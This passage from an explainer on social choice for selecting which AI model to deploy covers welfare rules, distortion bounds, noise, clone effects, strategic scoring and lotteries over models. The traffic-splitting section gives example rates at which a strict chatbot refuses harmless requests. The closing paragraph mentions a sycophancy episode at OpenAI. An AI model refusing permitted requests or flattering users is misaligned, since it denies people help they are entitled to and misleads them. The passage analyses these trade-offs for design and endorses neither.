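| Rule | Original scores | 20 points added | Stretched to run from 0 to 1 | Divided to add up to 1 |
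|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | A | A and B tie | B |
| Nash | B | A | B | B |
| Egalitarian | C | C | B | B |

The scores from stakeholders 1 to 3 span six points, while those from stakeholder 4 span five and those from stakeholder 5 only four. Stretching therefore makes a point from stakeholder 4 or 5 worth more than one from the others, and A's lead of 33 to 31 becomes a tie at 3 each. The egalitarian choice changes because the 5 that stakeholders 1 to 3 gave C is close to their lowest score and becomes only one sixth after stretching.

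Which column is right depends on why stakeholder 5 gave such low scores. If this person really gets little from any of the models, the original numbers are right and rescaling destroys that information. If they are just a harsh marker, rescaling corrects for it. The table can't show which explanation is true, because the scores would be the same in both cases. The Borda and Copeland rules give the same winner in every column because they use only each person's ranking, which none of these changes alters, and so they ignore how strongly anyone feels.

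### What one comparison per person can show

Many datasets contain only comparisons, not scores, and often just one comparison from each person. That can be too little to tell even which of two options has the higher total score, because a vote of 60 to 40 doesn't show how strongly either side feels. Halpern and colleagues say the same is true when answers are noisy, unless the probability of picking a response increases linearly with its lead in utility.

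*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming more about people. It describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, and a person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest total welfare.

1. Choose two responses whose features differ in a random direction, and ask one person which they prefer.
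2. Write down the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. A single answer says little. But over many random questions, the directions recorded for one person average out to point along that person's weights, because everything sideways cancels.
3. Averaging works equally well if each answer comes from a different person. The result then points along the average of everybody's weights, and its length differs from theirs by a known factor.
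4. An option's mean utility is its features multiplied by those average weights. The utilitarian rule needs nothing else.

Step 3 depends on every person's list of weights having the same overall length, so that nobody cares more about everything than anybody else does. This settles the comparison between people by assumption, much as stretching the scores does. The method also needs pairs that differ in every direction. Four finished models make only six pairs, but each new prompt produces new responses to compare, so a varied set of prompts might come close to covering every direction.

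The other welfare functions depend on how utility is spread across people, which one comparison per person can't reveal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the first ranks higher under the Nash rule. To apply that rule, a developer has to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one whose members care a great deal in opposite directions, but both populations split evenly on every question.

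Asking each person a second question can reveal what users disagree about. Suppose they disagree only about warmth or only about detail, and the developer doesn't know which. Half want more of it and half want less. The developer asks everyone to choose between two responses, one much warmer and slightly more detailed than the other, and then between two more, one much warmer and slightly less detailed. Whichever trait they disagree about, each question splits the users evenly. But if they disagree about warmth, each person picks the warmer response both times or neither time, and if they disagree about detail, each person picks the warmer response exactly once. The developer can therefore tell from each person's two answers whether a warmer model or a more detailed one would divide its users.

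Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the whole distribution of weights, and so to compute any of the welfare functions. One question per person is also enough if it asks whether they *strongly* prefer one response, for almost any definition of "strongly". According to Halpern and colleagues, other researchers get similar results by asking people to pick the best of three responses, and the time people take to answer also gives some information about how much they care.

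When the spread is known, Ge and colleagues suggest maximising the mean minus α times the standard deviation. In the four-model table, this rule picks A when α is below about 0.16, B between there and 0.75, and C above 0.75. Like other penalties on inequality, a large α can lower a model's value even when one stakeholder's score rises and nobody else's falls. For example, if stakeholder 5's score for C rose from 5 to 10 and the other scores stayed the same, C's value at α = 0.75 would fall from 5 to 4.5.

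### How much welfare rankings can lose

*Distortion* measures how far a rule that uses only rankings can fall short of the highest total utility. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues take the rankings as given and consider every set of utilities that could have produced them. For each set, they divide the total utility of the best option by that of the option the rule picked. The distortion is the largest of these ratios, so a perfect rule has a distortion of 1. The definition requires adding one person's utility to another's, which they concede isn't reasonable everywhere.

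Suppose five people each divide one point of utility between models X and Y, and three of them prefer X. X wins the vote. But those three may be almost indifferent and give each model about half a point, while the other two give their whole point to Y. Y's total is then about 3.5, which is 2.3 times X's total of about 1.5.

How bad the worst case gets depends mostly on what the theory assumes about people. The table gives the best guarantees any rule can offer for m models or d features.

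| Assumption | Picking one model | Drawing the model by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | Grows like m² | Grows like √m |
| Utility is a weighted sum of d known features | Between d² and d³ | Grows like √d |
| A person's cost is their distance from the model | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The first row comes from *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022), which introduces the lottery that achieves √m. The paper also shows that if the aim is the highest Nash welfare instead of the highest total, the loss under the best lottery grows only logarithmically with m. The second row comes from *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026). Its guarantee suits AI systems better than the first because a developer can add any number of candidates without weakening it, as long as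 the features stay the same.

The third row treats people and models as points in a space and assumes people prefer the closer model. An example with two users and two models shows where the 3 comes from. One user votes for X, the other votes for Y, and the developer picks X. The user who voted for X could be halfway between the models, at a distance of 1 from each, while the other user is exactly at Y, at a distance of 2 from X. The total distance is then 3 for X and 1 for Y. If the developer picked Y instead, the reverse arrangement would be just as bad. A coin toss gives an average total of 2 in either case, and no lottery can guarantee less.

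The lottery bound stood at 2.753 for more than three years before several teams lowered it in 2026. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, brought it down to 2.1248. They credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas in the analysis. They also cite a result relevant to the worst-off: a rule with distortion 3 for the average distance has distortion of at most 5 for the largest distance.

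These lotteries need full rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the distortion bounds for lotteries that use less information. A lottery that uses only the vote share for each pair of models can do no better than a distortion of 3, and one that uses only which model won each pair can do no better than 4. Knowing how people rank each set of three models improves the bound to 7/3.

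A company may not want to explain why it drew its model at random from a long list. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery between two options can always guarantee a distortion below 3, though in general the improvement is extremely small. The guarantee becomes useful when one option is popular. In the four-model table, A is the first choice of 60% of the stakeholders. Their formula draws A with a probability of 79% and one other model the rest of the time, which guarantees a distortion of at most 2.05. The company could also use these probabilities to split its traffic between the two models.

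Much here depends on the distance assumption, which is doubtful for AI models. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that it implies that if one person likes both X and Y, and another likes X, the second person must like Y too. But someone who uses X for poetry may have no use for Y, even if a programmer likes both. A ratio of distances also isn't a ratio of benefits. If benefit is 1 minus distance, tripling a distance from 0.01 to 0.03 only lowers the benefit from 0.99 to 0.97, while tripling it from 0.33 to 0.99 lowers the benefit from 0.67 to 0.01.

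Gölz and colleagues drop the distances and assume instead that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula. A number β sets how reliably they pick the response they like more. With one comparison per person and many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. Votes are more informative when voters are less reliable, because someone with a slight preference then often picks the other response, while someone with a strong preference rarely does. The vote shares therefore carry some information about the strength of preferences, which is lost when everyone always picks their favourite.

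A population with β = 5 shows how the loss arises. Suppose 20% of users value one special model at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special model at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Votes split almost evenly between every pair of models, so no rule can identify the special model from them. Yet the special model has a mean utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for any other. The lottery behind Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The Borda rule can do worse, but its worst case is at most the square of the formula, which is 6.4 for β = 5.

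These are all worst cases, and ordinary cases look much milder. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if everyone's utilities are independent and uniformly distributed over an interval, the Borda rule has the highest expected total utility of any rule that uses rankings. In experiments with real and simulated preferences, they found that it lost very little utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. A single lottery for everybody had an average distortion of 1.28 for its worst-served group, and a method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08.

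### Noise and the worst-served group

Even a perfectly designed question leaves sampling error, which affects the egalitarian rule most. The utilitarian rule averages all the ratings, while the egalitarian rule uses only those from the lowest-scoring group, which may be small. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that group makes up 2% of users, the method needs ten times as many comparisons in total as it would at 20%, unless the developer recruits more of the group's members.

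Small groups also bias the comparison between models. Suppose model P has a true mean score of 5 with each of five groups, while model Q has 9 with four groups and 4.5 with the fifth. The egalitarian rule should pick P because its lowest group mean is higher. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each group has 25 raters, each group's measured mean is typically off by about 0.5. P's lowest measured score is the lowest of five means with this error, so it averages only 4.4, while Q's averages about 4.5. The rule therefore picks Q about 55% of the time. With 400 raters in each group, it picks P about 99% of the time.

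Choosing the model with the highest minimum score, when many models have noisy scores, produces an error in the opposite direction. If ten models each have one clearly worst-served group with a true score of 4, and the measurements are again off by about 0.5, the winner will appear to score nearly 4.8 only because its measurement error happened to be the most favorable.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this kind of luck in real training runs, using accuracy rather than a welfare function. For each of 75 runs, they split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference indistinguishable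 from zero.

More validation data improved checkpoint selection only slightly. In 60 runs on mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. In a separate test on common-sense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points. Neither gain was enough to show that choosing a checkpoint beats keeping the last one. The choice of metric made a larger difference in mathematics. With the full validation set, selecting by the accuracy of generated answers beat selecting by validation loss by 0.71 points.

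An egalitarian developer would have an even worse problem, because a group that supplies 5% of 313 validation examples supplies only about 16, half the smallest number that Chang and colleagues tried. Checkpoints from one run tend to resemble each other, though, and the differences between separately trained models may be large enough to detect despite this much noise. A developer can easily check this by choosing the model on half of the ratings and scoring the winner on the other half.

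### Who draws up the list

Another difficulty is that a pool with several checkpoints from the same run contains near-duplicates. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding copies of a candidate can't change the result, apart from which copy wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the Borda rule fails this test, and that standard reward learning fails a version of it for near-copies.

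In the four-model table, suppose the developer adds A2, a copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original. A gains a point from all five stakeholders, while B gains one only from stakeholders 4 and 5, who prefer it to both versions of A. The Borda points become 14 for A and 13 for B, so A wins. Under plurality, copies take votes from the original. If two near-copies each win the first-place vote of one of A's three supporters, A's clear win turns into a five-way tie.

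*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) warns that it is easy to copy a whole model and fine-tune it slightly, and that people will probably rank such copies next to each other. It also notes that clones in this sense needn't be alike, since two extreme options from opposite ends of a debate count as clones if everybody ranks them in the last two places.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix for reward learning that weights each response by how much of the surrounding space it has to itself, so that near-copies share one weight. If A and A2 each count as half a model, and a model's comparison with itself counts as a tie, B leads again by 13.5 to 12.75. But somebody must first define how close two models have to be to count as copies, and a developer who favours one model could exploit that definition too.

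Adding copies of a model doesn't affect the result under rules that use raw scores, because a model's total doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes this protection. A and B then tie, but if the developer withdraws D, the totals become 3 for A and 2.7 for B. D is the same weak model that helped B under the Borda rule.

No rule protects against leaving out a good candidate. A developer who wants B can drop A under the utilitarian rule or drop C under the egalitarian one, and B wins in either case. Stakeholders who see only the final list couldn't tell that a candidate had been dropped.

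The choice of which pairs a leaderboard shows people can affect the ranking in a similar way. Three of the five stakeholders prefer A to B, and B ranks first under the Bradley–Terry fit only because it does better against C and D. If a site showed A against B often enough, the fit would have to match A's 60% win rate against B, and A would move ahead. Gölz and colleagues prove that under some ways of sampling pairs, the top-ranked model can be worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor. They single out LMArena, which they call by its earlier name, Chatbot Arena, for showing new and highly ranked models more often. The site gives extra weight to rarely shown pairs, which should reduce this effect.

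### Dishonest scores

The stakeholders can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no ordinary voting rule can fully prevent this.

Asking for scores doesn't stop stakeholders from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Stakeholder 4 prefers B to A and gives B a 7. If this person reports a 10 instead, B's total rises to 34 and B beats A, which has 33. The egalitarian rule is even easier to exploit. If stakeholder 1 gives 0 to everything except A, then A wins because it is the only model whose lowest score is above 0. This moves the choice from C, the favourite of the worst-off stakeholder, to the model that this stakeholder likes least. If stakeholder 5 also gives 0 to everything except C, all four models tie at 0.

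However, the theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two models, where voting against one's favourite can only hurt. It also doesn't apply if the models can be placed along a line in the way Black described, as they can in the table. Nobody then has a reason to lie if the rule picks the middle stakeholder's favourite. Stakeholders 4 and 5 would like something other than A, but they are already on the far side of the middle, so nothing they report can move the middle towards them. The theorem also doesn't show how often lying would help, or whether anyone would know enough about the other votes to try it.

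A lottery can also remove the incentive to misreport rankings. The *harmonic rule* uses the same points as the Dowdall rule (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on). Half the time it draws a model with probability proportional to its points, and the other half it gives every model an equal chance. Moving a model up a ranking shifts probability towards it by an amount that doesn't depend on the other voters, so ranking the models honestly is always a voter's best strategy. Ebadian and colleagues report that the rule's distortion grows like √(m log m) when each voter's utilities add up to 1, only slightly faster than the √m of the best lottery. But in the four-model table, the rule would deploy D 19% of the time, even though every stakeholder prefers both B and C to D.

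Drawing one stakeholder at random and deploying that person's favourite is just as safe from lying, and it never picks D. Under the distance assumption, its distortion is 3 − 2/n for n people, or 2.6 here. However, B, the compromise, has only a 20% chance of being chosen.

The risk of strategic scoring depends on who does the rating. Five department heads who know one another's views could easily score strategically. One anonymous user among a thousand can move a mean on a 0-to-10 scale by at most 0.01, but could still veto a model if the egalitarian rule treated every user as a separate stakeholder. Applying the rule to group means limits this influence, because one member of a group of 200 can shift the group's mean by at most 0.05.

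## How can a rule be chosen, or the choice of one rule be avoided?

Some rules don't suit what the scores mean, so a buyer can exclude them without debating fairness. Axioms exclude others. For example, a buyer who insists on deploying the Condorcet winner whenever one exists can't use the Borda rule.

This often leaves several rules to choose from. If scores are fully comparable and have a meaningful zero, the developer can use any p-mean, and the model chosen from the four-model table could be A, B or C, depending on the p-mean. So the developer needs some other way to decide.

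### Picking the most consistent rule

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the ballots to choose the rule, through a method called Aggregation by Consistency. The method is based on the assumption that a good rule would give much the same result if the developer repeated the survey with other people. Since there is usually only one survey, the method splits its ballots into groups that stand in for separate surveys.

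1. Assign each voter at random to one of two groups.
2. Apply every candidate rule to each group separately. Count the pairs of options that a rule's two rankings put in opposite orders, and count half for any pair that is tied in either ranking.
3. Repeat this with many random splits, and pick the rule with the lowest average count.

Suppose a third of the voters rank three options X, Y, Z, another third X, Z, Y, and the rest Y, Z, X. Plurality ranks the options X, Y, Z, and the two groups will often agree on that order. The *veto rule*, which favours options with few last places, ties all three across all voters, because each comes last equally often. If X has more last places than Y in one group, it has fewer in the other. On every pair, the two groups' veto rankings therefore either contradict each other or show a tie. With at least six voters, the average disagreement count is at least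 1.5 out of 3 for veto and at most 1.31 for plurality, so the method picks plurality.

Berker and colleagues prove that if every voter reverses their ballot, the method reverses its choice of scoring rule, for example from plurality to veto. They also prove that it picks plurality when only the first places carry information and there are enough ballots. No method that picks the rule by adding up voters' satisfaction with the final ranking can guarantee this. But if some voters move a model up their ballots, the method may switch to a rule that ranks that model lower. Every rule-picking method that treats voters alike and has the reversal property shares this flaw.

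In tests on artificial ballots, which the researchers made by adding noise to a true ranking, the most consistent rule was also the most accurate. They also tested the rules on 25 American city elections that had used instant-runoff voting. Instant-runoff was the least consistent rule tested in some of these elections, and in 21 of them at least one rule gave identical rankings in every split.

Another test, closer to a score table, used 119 proposals for telescope time, each scored by six to eight reviewers. The researchers split each proposal's scores in half, ranked the proposals using each half, and measured how far the two rankings disagreed, from 0 for the same order to 1 for the reverse.

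| How the scores were combined | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean (the Nash rule) | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.371 |
| Highest score | 0.409 |
| Lowest score (the egalitarian rule) | 0.444 |

By this test the utilitarian rule ranks first, the Nash rule is just behind, and the egalitarian rule comes last. This ranking reflects noise rather than fairness, because the egalitarian rule uses the lowest score, which depends on one reviewer. A developer who followed the result would drop the egalitarian rule because the worst-off user's score is hard to measure. It might be better to collect more ratings from that user's group.

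With plenty of data, the method doesn't help to choose between these rules. Suppose each stakeholder in the four-model table is a group with thousands of members. Almost any random split would reproduce the same group means, so the sum would pick A in both halves, the product B and the minimum C. All three rules would be perfectly consistent, and the moral disagreement would remain. Consistency is more useful as a check on whether there are enough ratings for a rule that the developer has chosen for other reasons.

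### Asking people what a fair compromise is

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to advise an imaginary local health department by picking the "best compromise" among three proposals. Each proposal would bring some benefit, such as cheaper visits or shorter waits, to each of three equally large groups. The main scenarios used only benefits of 1, 51 and 101. In 18 of them, the proposal with the largest sum of benefits was not the one with the largest product. Some participants also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both. Each row of the table covers 216 answers.

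| Charts shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |

The product won easily, even with the chart designed to suggest the sum. The answers without charts are harder to trust. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of those answers picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

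It is less clear that participants were following the product. With these three values, the two rules can strictly disagree only when benefits of 1, 101 and 101 compete with 51, 51 and 51. The product favours the equal proposal, by 132,651 to 10,201, but so would the egalitarian rule and anyone who likes equal shares. Moore and colleagues report that participants also preferred the product to the minimum. The three-value scenarios can show this only when proposals tie on their lowest benefit, because any proposal whose lowest benefit is 51 has a larger product than any proposal whose lowest benefit is 1. A second set of scenarios used random values from 1 to 101, but participants saw them without charts.

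A follow-up could add 100 to every benefit. The product would then be higher for the unequal proposal (4,080,501 against 3,442,951), but people who prefer equal shares would still choose the equal one.

People choose different principles depending on how a study poses the question. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants, some of whom chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position. They were more likely than participants who knew their position to choose a principle that put the worst-off first. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. This supports Rawls over Harsanyi, who expected people behind the veil to maximise the average. But Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bruner in which participants preferred the highest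 total to the highest minimum.

Most people may want to protect the worst-off unless others would lose too much, which would fit all of this. That doesn't determine p, but it may be enough to choose a model, since B wins in the four-model table at every p from about −2.2 to 0.73.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

An organisation that has made many such choices may already follow an unwritten rule. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer that rule from past choices. It assumes the decision-maker was maximising a weighted p-mean, and looks for the p and weights that best explain which options were chosen.

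Suppose a manager faced the four-model table and preferred B to both A and C. If all five stakeholders count equally, the manager's p must lie in the range where B wins. But a utilitarian who gave stakeholder 4 a weight of 30% and the others 17.5% each would have made the same choices. We would need to see more decisions to tell whether the manager is concerned about low scores or favours one person. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of stakeholders if the weights are known, but slightly faster than linearly if they aren't.

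Their main test used the estimated preferences of 18 people involved with an American food-donation charity, including donors, volunteers and staff, but simulated the decisions. The researchers picked a p and random weights, generated noisy choices from them, and checked whether their algorithm could recover both. It did better with more choices and less noise. It was less reliable at finding p when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, which is a drawback because negative values are the ones that protect the worst-off. The test shows that the method can find a p-mean when there is one, but gives no evidence that the charity's staff were using one.

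Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a learned rule could imitate a successful decision-maker, and argue that restricting it to p-means reduces the ethical risk. But the restricted rule could still give almost no weight to a group that past managers ignored. They also propose using the method as an audit, which would be safer. Auditors would work out what weights the past choices imply and ask whether anyone would defend those weights in public.

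Decisions also go out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 and fitted it to the values of the time. Continuing to use it would have held back the moral changes that followed.

### Showing what each rule would choose

A developer can also compute which model each plausible rule would choose, then show the decision-makers those models instead of the formulas. In the four-model table, the board would see three columns of scores: 10, 10, 10, 2, 1 for A; 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 for B; and 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 for C. People can reasonably debate those scores even if they have no opinion about p. When the pool is large, a portfolio that covers every p keeps the list short.

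Sometimes the rules all pick the same model, so there is no need to choose between them. In a simulation, Freedman had juries of 30 invented people rank possible answers to three questions, then applied four voting rules. The rules usually picked the same answer in seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from the same century, and in one of the three cases where the jury mixed three centuries. Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand, so the exact counts mean little, but checking first whether the rules agree takes almost no effort.

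### Offering several models

The choice of rule can matter less if the developer deploys two models and lets each person use the one they prefer. These are the best scores each of the five stakeholders can get from each of three possible pairs.

| Pair | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10, 10, 10, 7, 3 | 40 | 21,000 | 3 |
| A and C | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 40 | 25,000 | 5 |
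| B and C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 33 | 12,005 | 5 |

With one model, the sum, the product and the minimum each picked a different winner. With two models, A and C have the highest product and tie for the highest sum and the highest minimum, so all three rules can select them. B was the best compromise when everyone had to share one model, but these rules no longer require it. Leximin would still select B and C, because their second-lowest score is 7, compared with 5 for A and C.

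Real users seem to need a similar spread. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models from the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMArena), in 116 languages. Six models chosen to complement one another covered twice as many votes as the overall top six. Grok-4, one of the overall top five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, though placings like this may be noisy because some language groups are small. The data don't identify voters, so the researchers had to treat every vote as a separate user.

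*Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding a small set of candidates that includes, for each task, at least one that does well on it. The method saves effort by testing new candidates mainly on tasks that the current set fails.

In one simulation, giving each user their own model improved responses only slightly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' tastes from Arena votes and simulated giving each user one of ten models. For 53% of users, the best choice was not Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average. Yet responses from the personally chosen models would beat Gemini's only 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no gain.

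Describing the user's tastes in Gemini's instructions worked better, with a predicted win rate of 68% over its ordinary responses. On the same prompts, picking the best of ten models' responses for each user and prompt achieved 65%, at a much higher cost. Much of the gain from instructions came from a preference for links. All these figures are predictions from a model of users' choices, not results from live users. Still, a developer whose users disagree about length or tone should probably try adjustable instructions before maintaining several models. Instructions are less likely to help if the model writes poorly in the user's language. An average win rate can also obscure large gains for a small group.

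### Splitting traffic at random

Letting users choose a model doesn't work when a restriction is meant to protect someone else, because a person who wants help with something dangerous will pick the most permissive model. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) considers sending each conversation to a randomly chosen version instead. In its example, a strict chatbot and a lenient one make opposite mistakes.

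| | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient version | 1% | 2% |
| Two thirds strict, one third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |
| Stakeholder's limit | 0.5% (safety team) | 9% (hospital) |

Neither version meets both limits, but the mixture does. Any strict share from 62.5% to 70% would work. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, the strict share must be at least 87.5%, so no mixture satisfies all three parties.

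Teh and Goldberg propose minimising the number of stakeholders who reject the mixture. This doesn't settle their own example, because only the regulator rejects a 65% share and only the hospital rejects a 90% share, so somebody still has to decide whose limit matters more. Counting rejections also treats a near miss the same as a gross violation.

This method suits stakeholders who can't or won't state their limits. The developer proposes a series of mixtures, and the stakeholder's yes-or-no answers locate the boundary between those they accept and those they reject. It matters a great deal which stakeholders the developer asks. If it samples them at random, the number it must ask for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, the mixture chosen after asking 120 at random drew, on average, fewer than ten more rejections than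 the best possible mixture.

A fixed panel has no such guarantee. Suppose everyone on the panel accepts any mixture of versions 1 and 2, while everyone else accepts only version 1. The panel's answers give the developer no reason to avoid version 2. A company that always consults the same large customers is in this position.

One objection to lotteries is that they treat similar users differently. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes a standard principle, individual fairness, which requires a model to make similar predictions about similar people. Under a lottery, one patient could get an answer and another a refusal to the same question, purely by chance. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists a related complaint, that luck alone determines who bears the errors of a randomised system.

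*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a single coin toss between two equally deserving people is fair beforehand but not afterwards, since one of them loses. Over many tosses, each wins about half the time. Randomising therefore seems more acceptable for repeated, low-stakes decisions, such as everyday chatbot requests, than for a single decision about someone's treatment. Not randomising may be arbitrary too, like choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90. If the same model is always used, the people it misjudges lose every time. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for choosing at random among models of similar performance when a resource is scarce.

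For a chatbot, it also matters whether the version is drawn once per user or again for each conversation. Drawing once per user leaves a third of users permanently with the lenient version. Drawing for each conversation spreads that version across all users, but lets people retry. If only the lenient version would answer a dangerous question, someone who asks it in ten conversations has a 98% chance of reaching that version at least once, which an average rate of harmful replies doesn't measure.

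Some systems can't be divided among users. A dam has one water level, and members of an online forum who see different posts removed are no longer in the same discussion. In these cases somebody has to choose a single model, and so a way of choosing it. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes a drawback of reusing one fixed decision rule: its decisions may repeatedly match some viewpoints and override others.

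### Who sets the rule, and when

Developers usually choose the rule themselves, often without noticing. Bachmann and colleagues argue that a democratic process, for instance a deliberative council with expert advisers, should decide questions such as how much weight each group gets. They also want stakeholders to agree on metrics and binding thresholds for the system at the start of development. For numerical thresholds, they recommend procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or tactical votes.

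A council could use the same idea to set p. If five members propose 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and minus infinity, the median is 0.5, and the choice from the four-model table is B.

The median gives little protection once people know the scores. Stakeholders 1 to 3 each get a 10 from A, so if they have seen the table they will all propose p = 1. They are a majority, so the median is 1 and A wins. Berker and colleagues cite studies of real elections in which voters preferred whichever rule helped their candidate. A developer has the same temptation and more power. It can justify choosing whichever model is cheapest to run by citing Harsanyi for A, Nash for B or Rawls for C.

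Fixing the rule before anyone sees the scores removes most of this opportunity. It also puts people in something like the situation of Weidinger and colleagues' participants, who thought more about fairness when they didn't know their own position. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* connects Rawls's veil with deliberate ignorance, where people or institutions choose not to know something that might bias them. If a board wants to compare the models' scores before choosing a rule, someone can first remove the names of the models and stakeholders. But some groups can predict how a rule will affect them without seeing the scores. Speakers of a minority language, for example, know that a headcount will go against them, so they need a say in the weights as well as in the formula.

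The rating scale and the list of candidates can change the winner even when the formula is fixed, so the developer also has to commit in writing to the candidate pool, the groups and their weights, the rating scale and its zero point, the minimum number of raters per group, and the way to break ties. The same document should include any veto, such as the one OpenAI gave its expert testers after the sycophancy episode, and the grounds for using it. The document will need revising as values and products change, but a revision should apply only to the next release.
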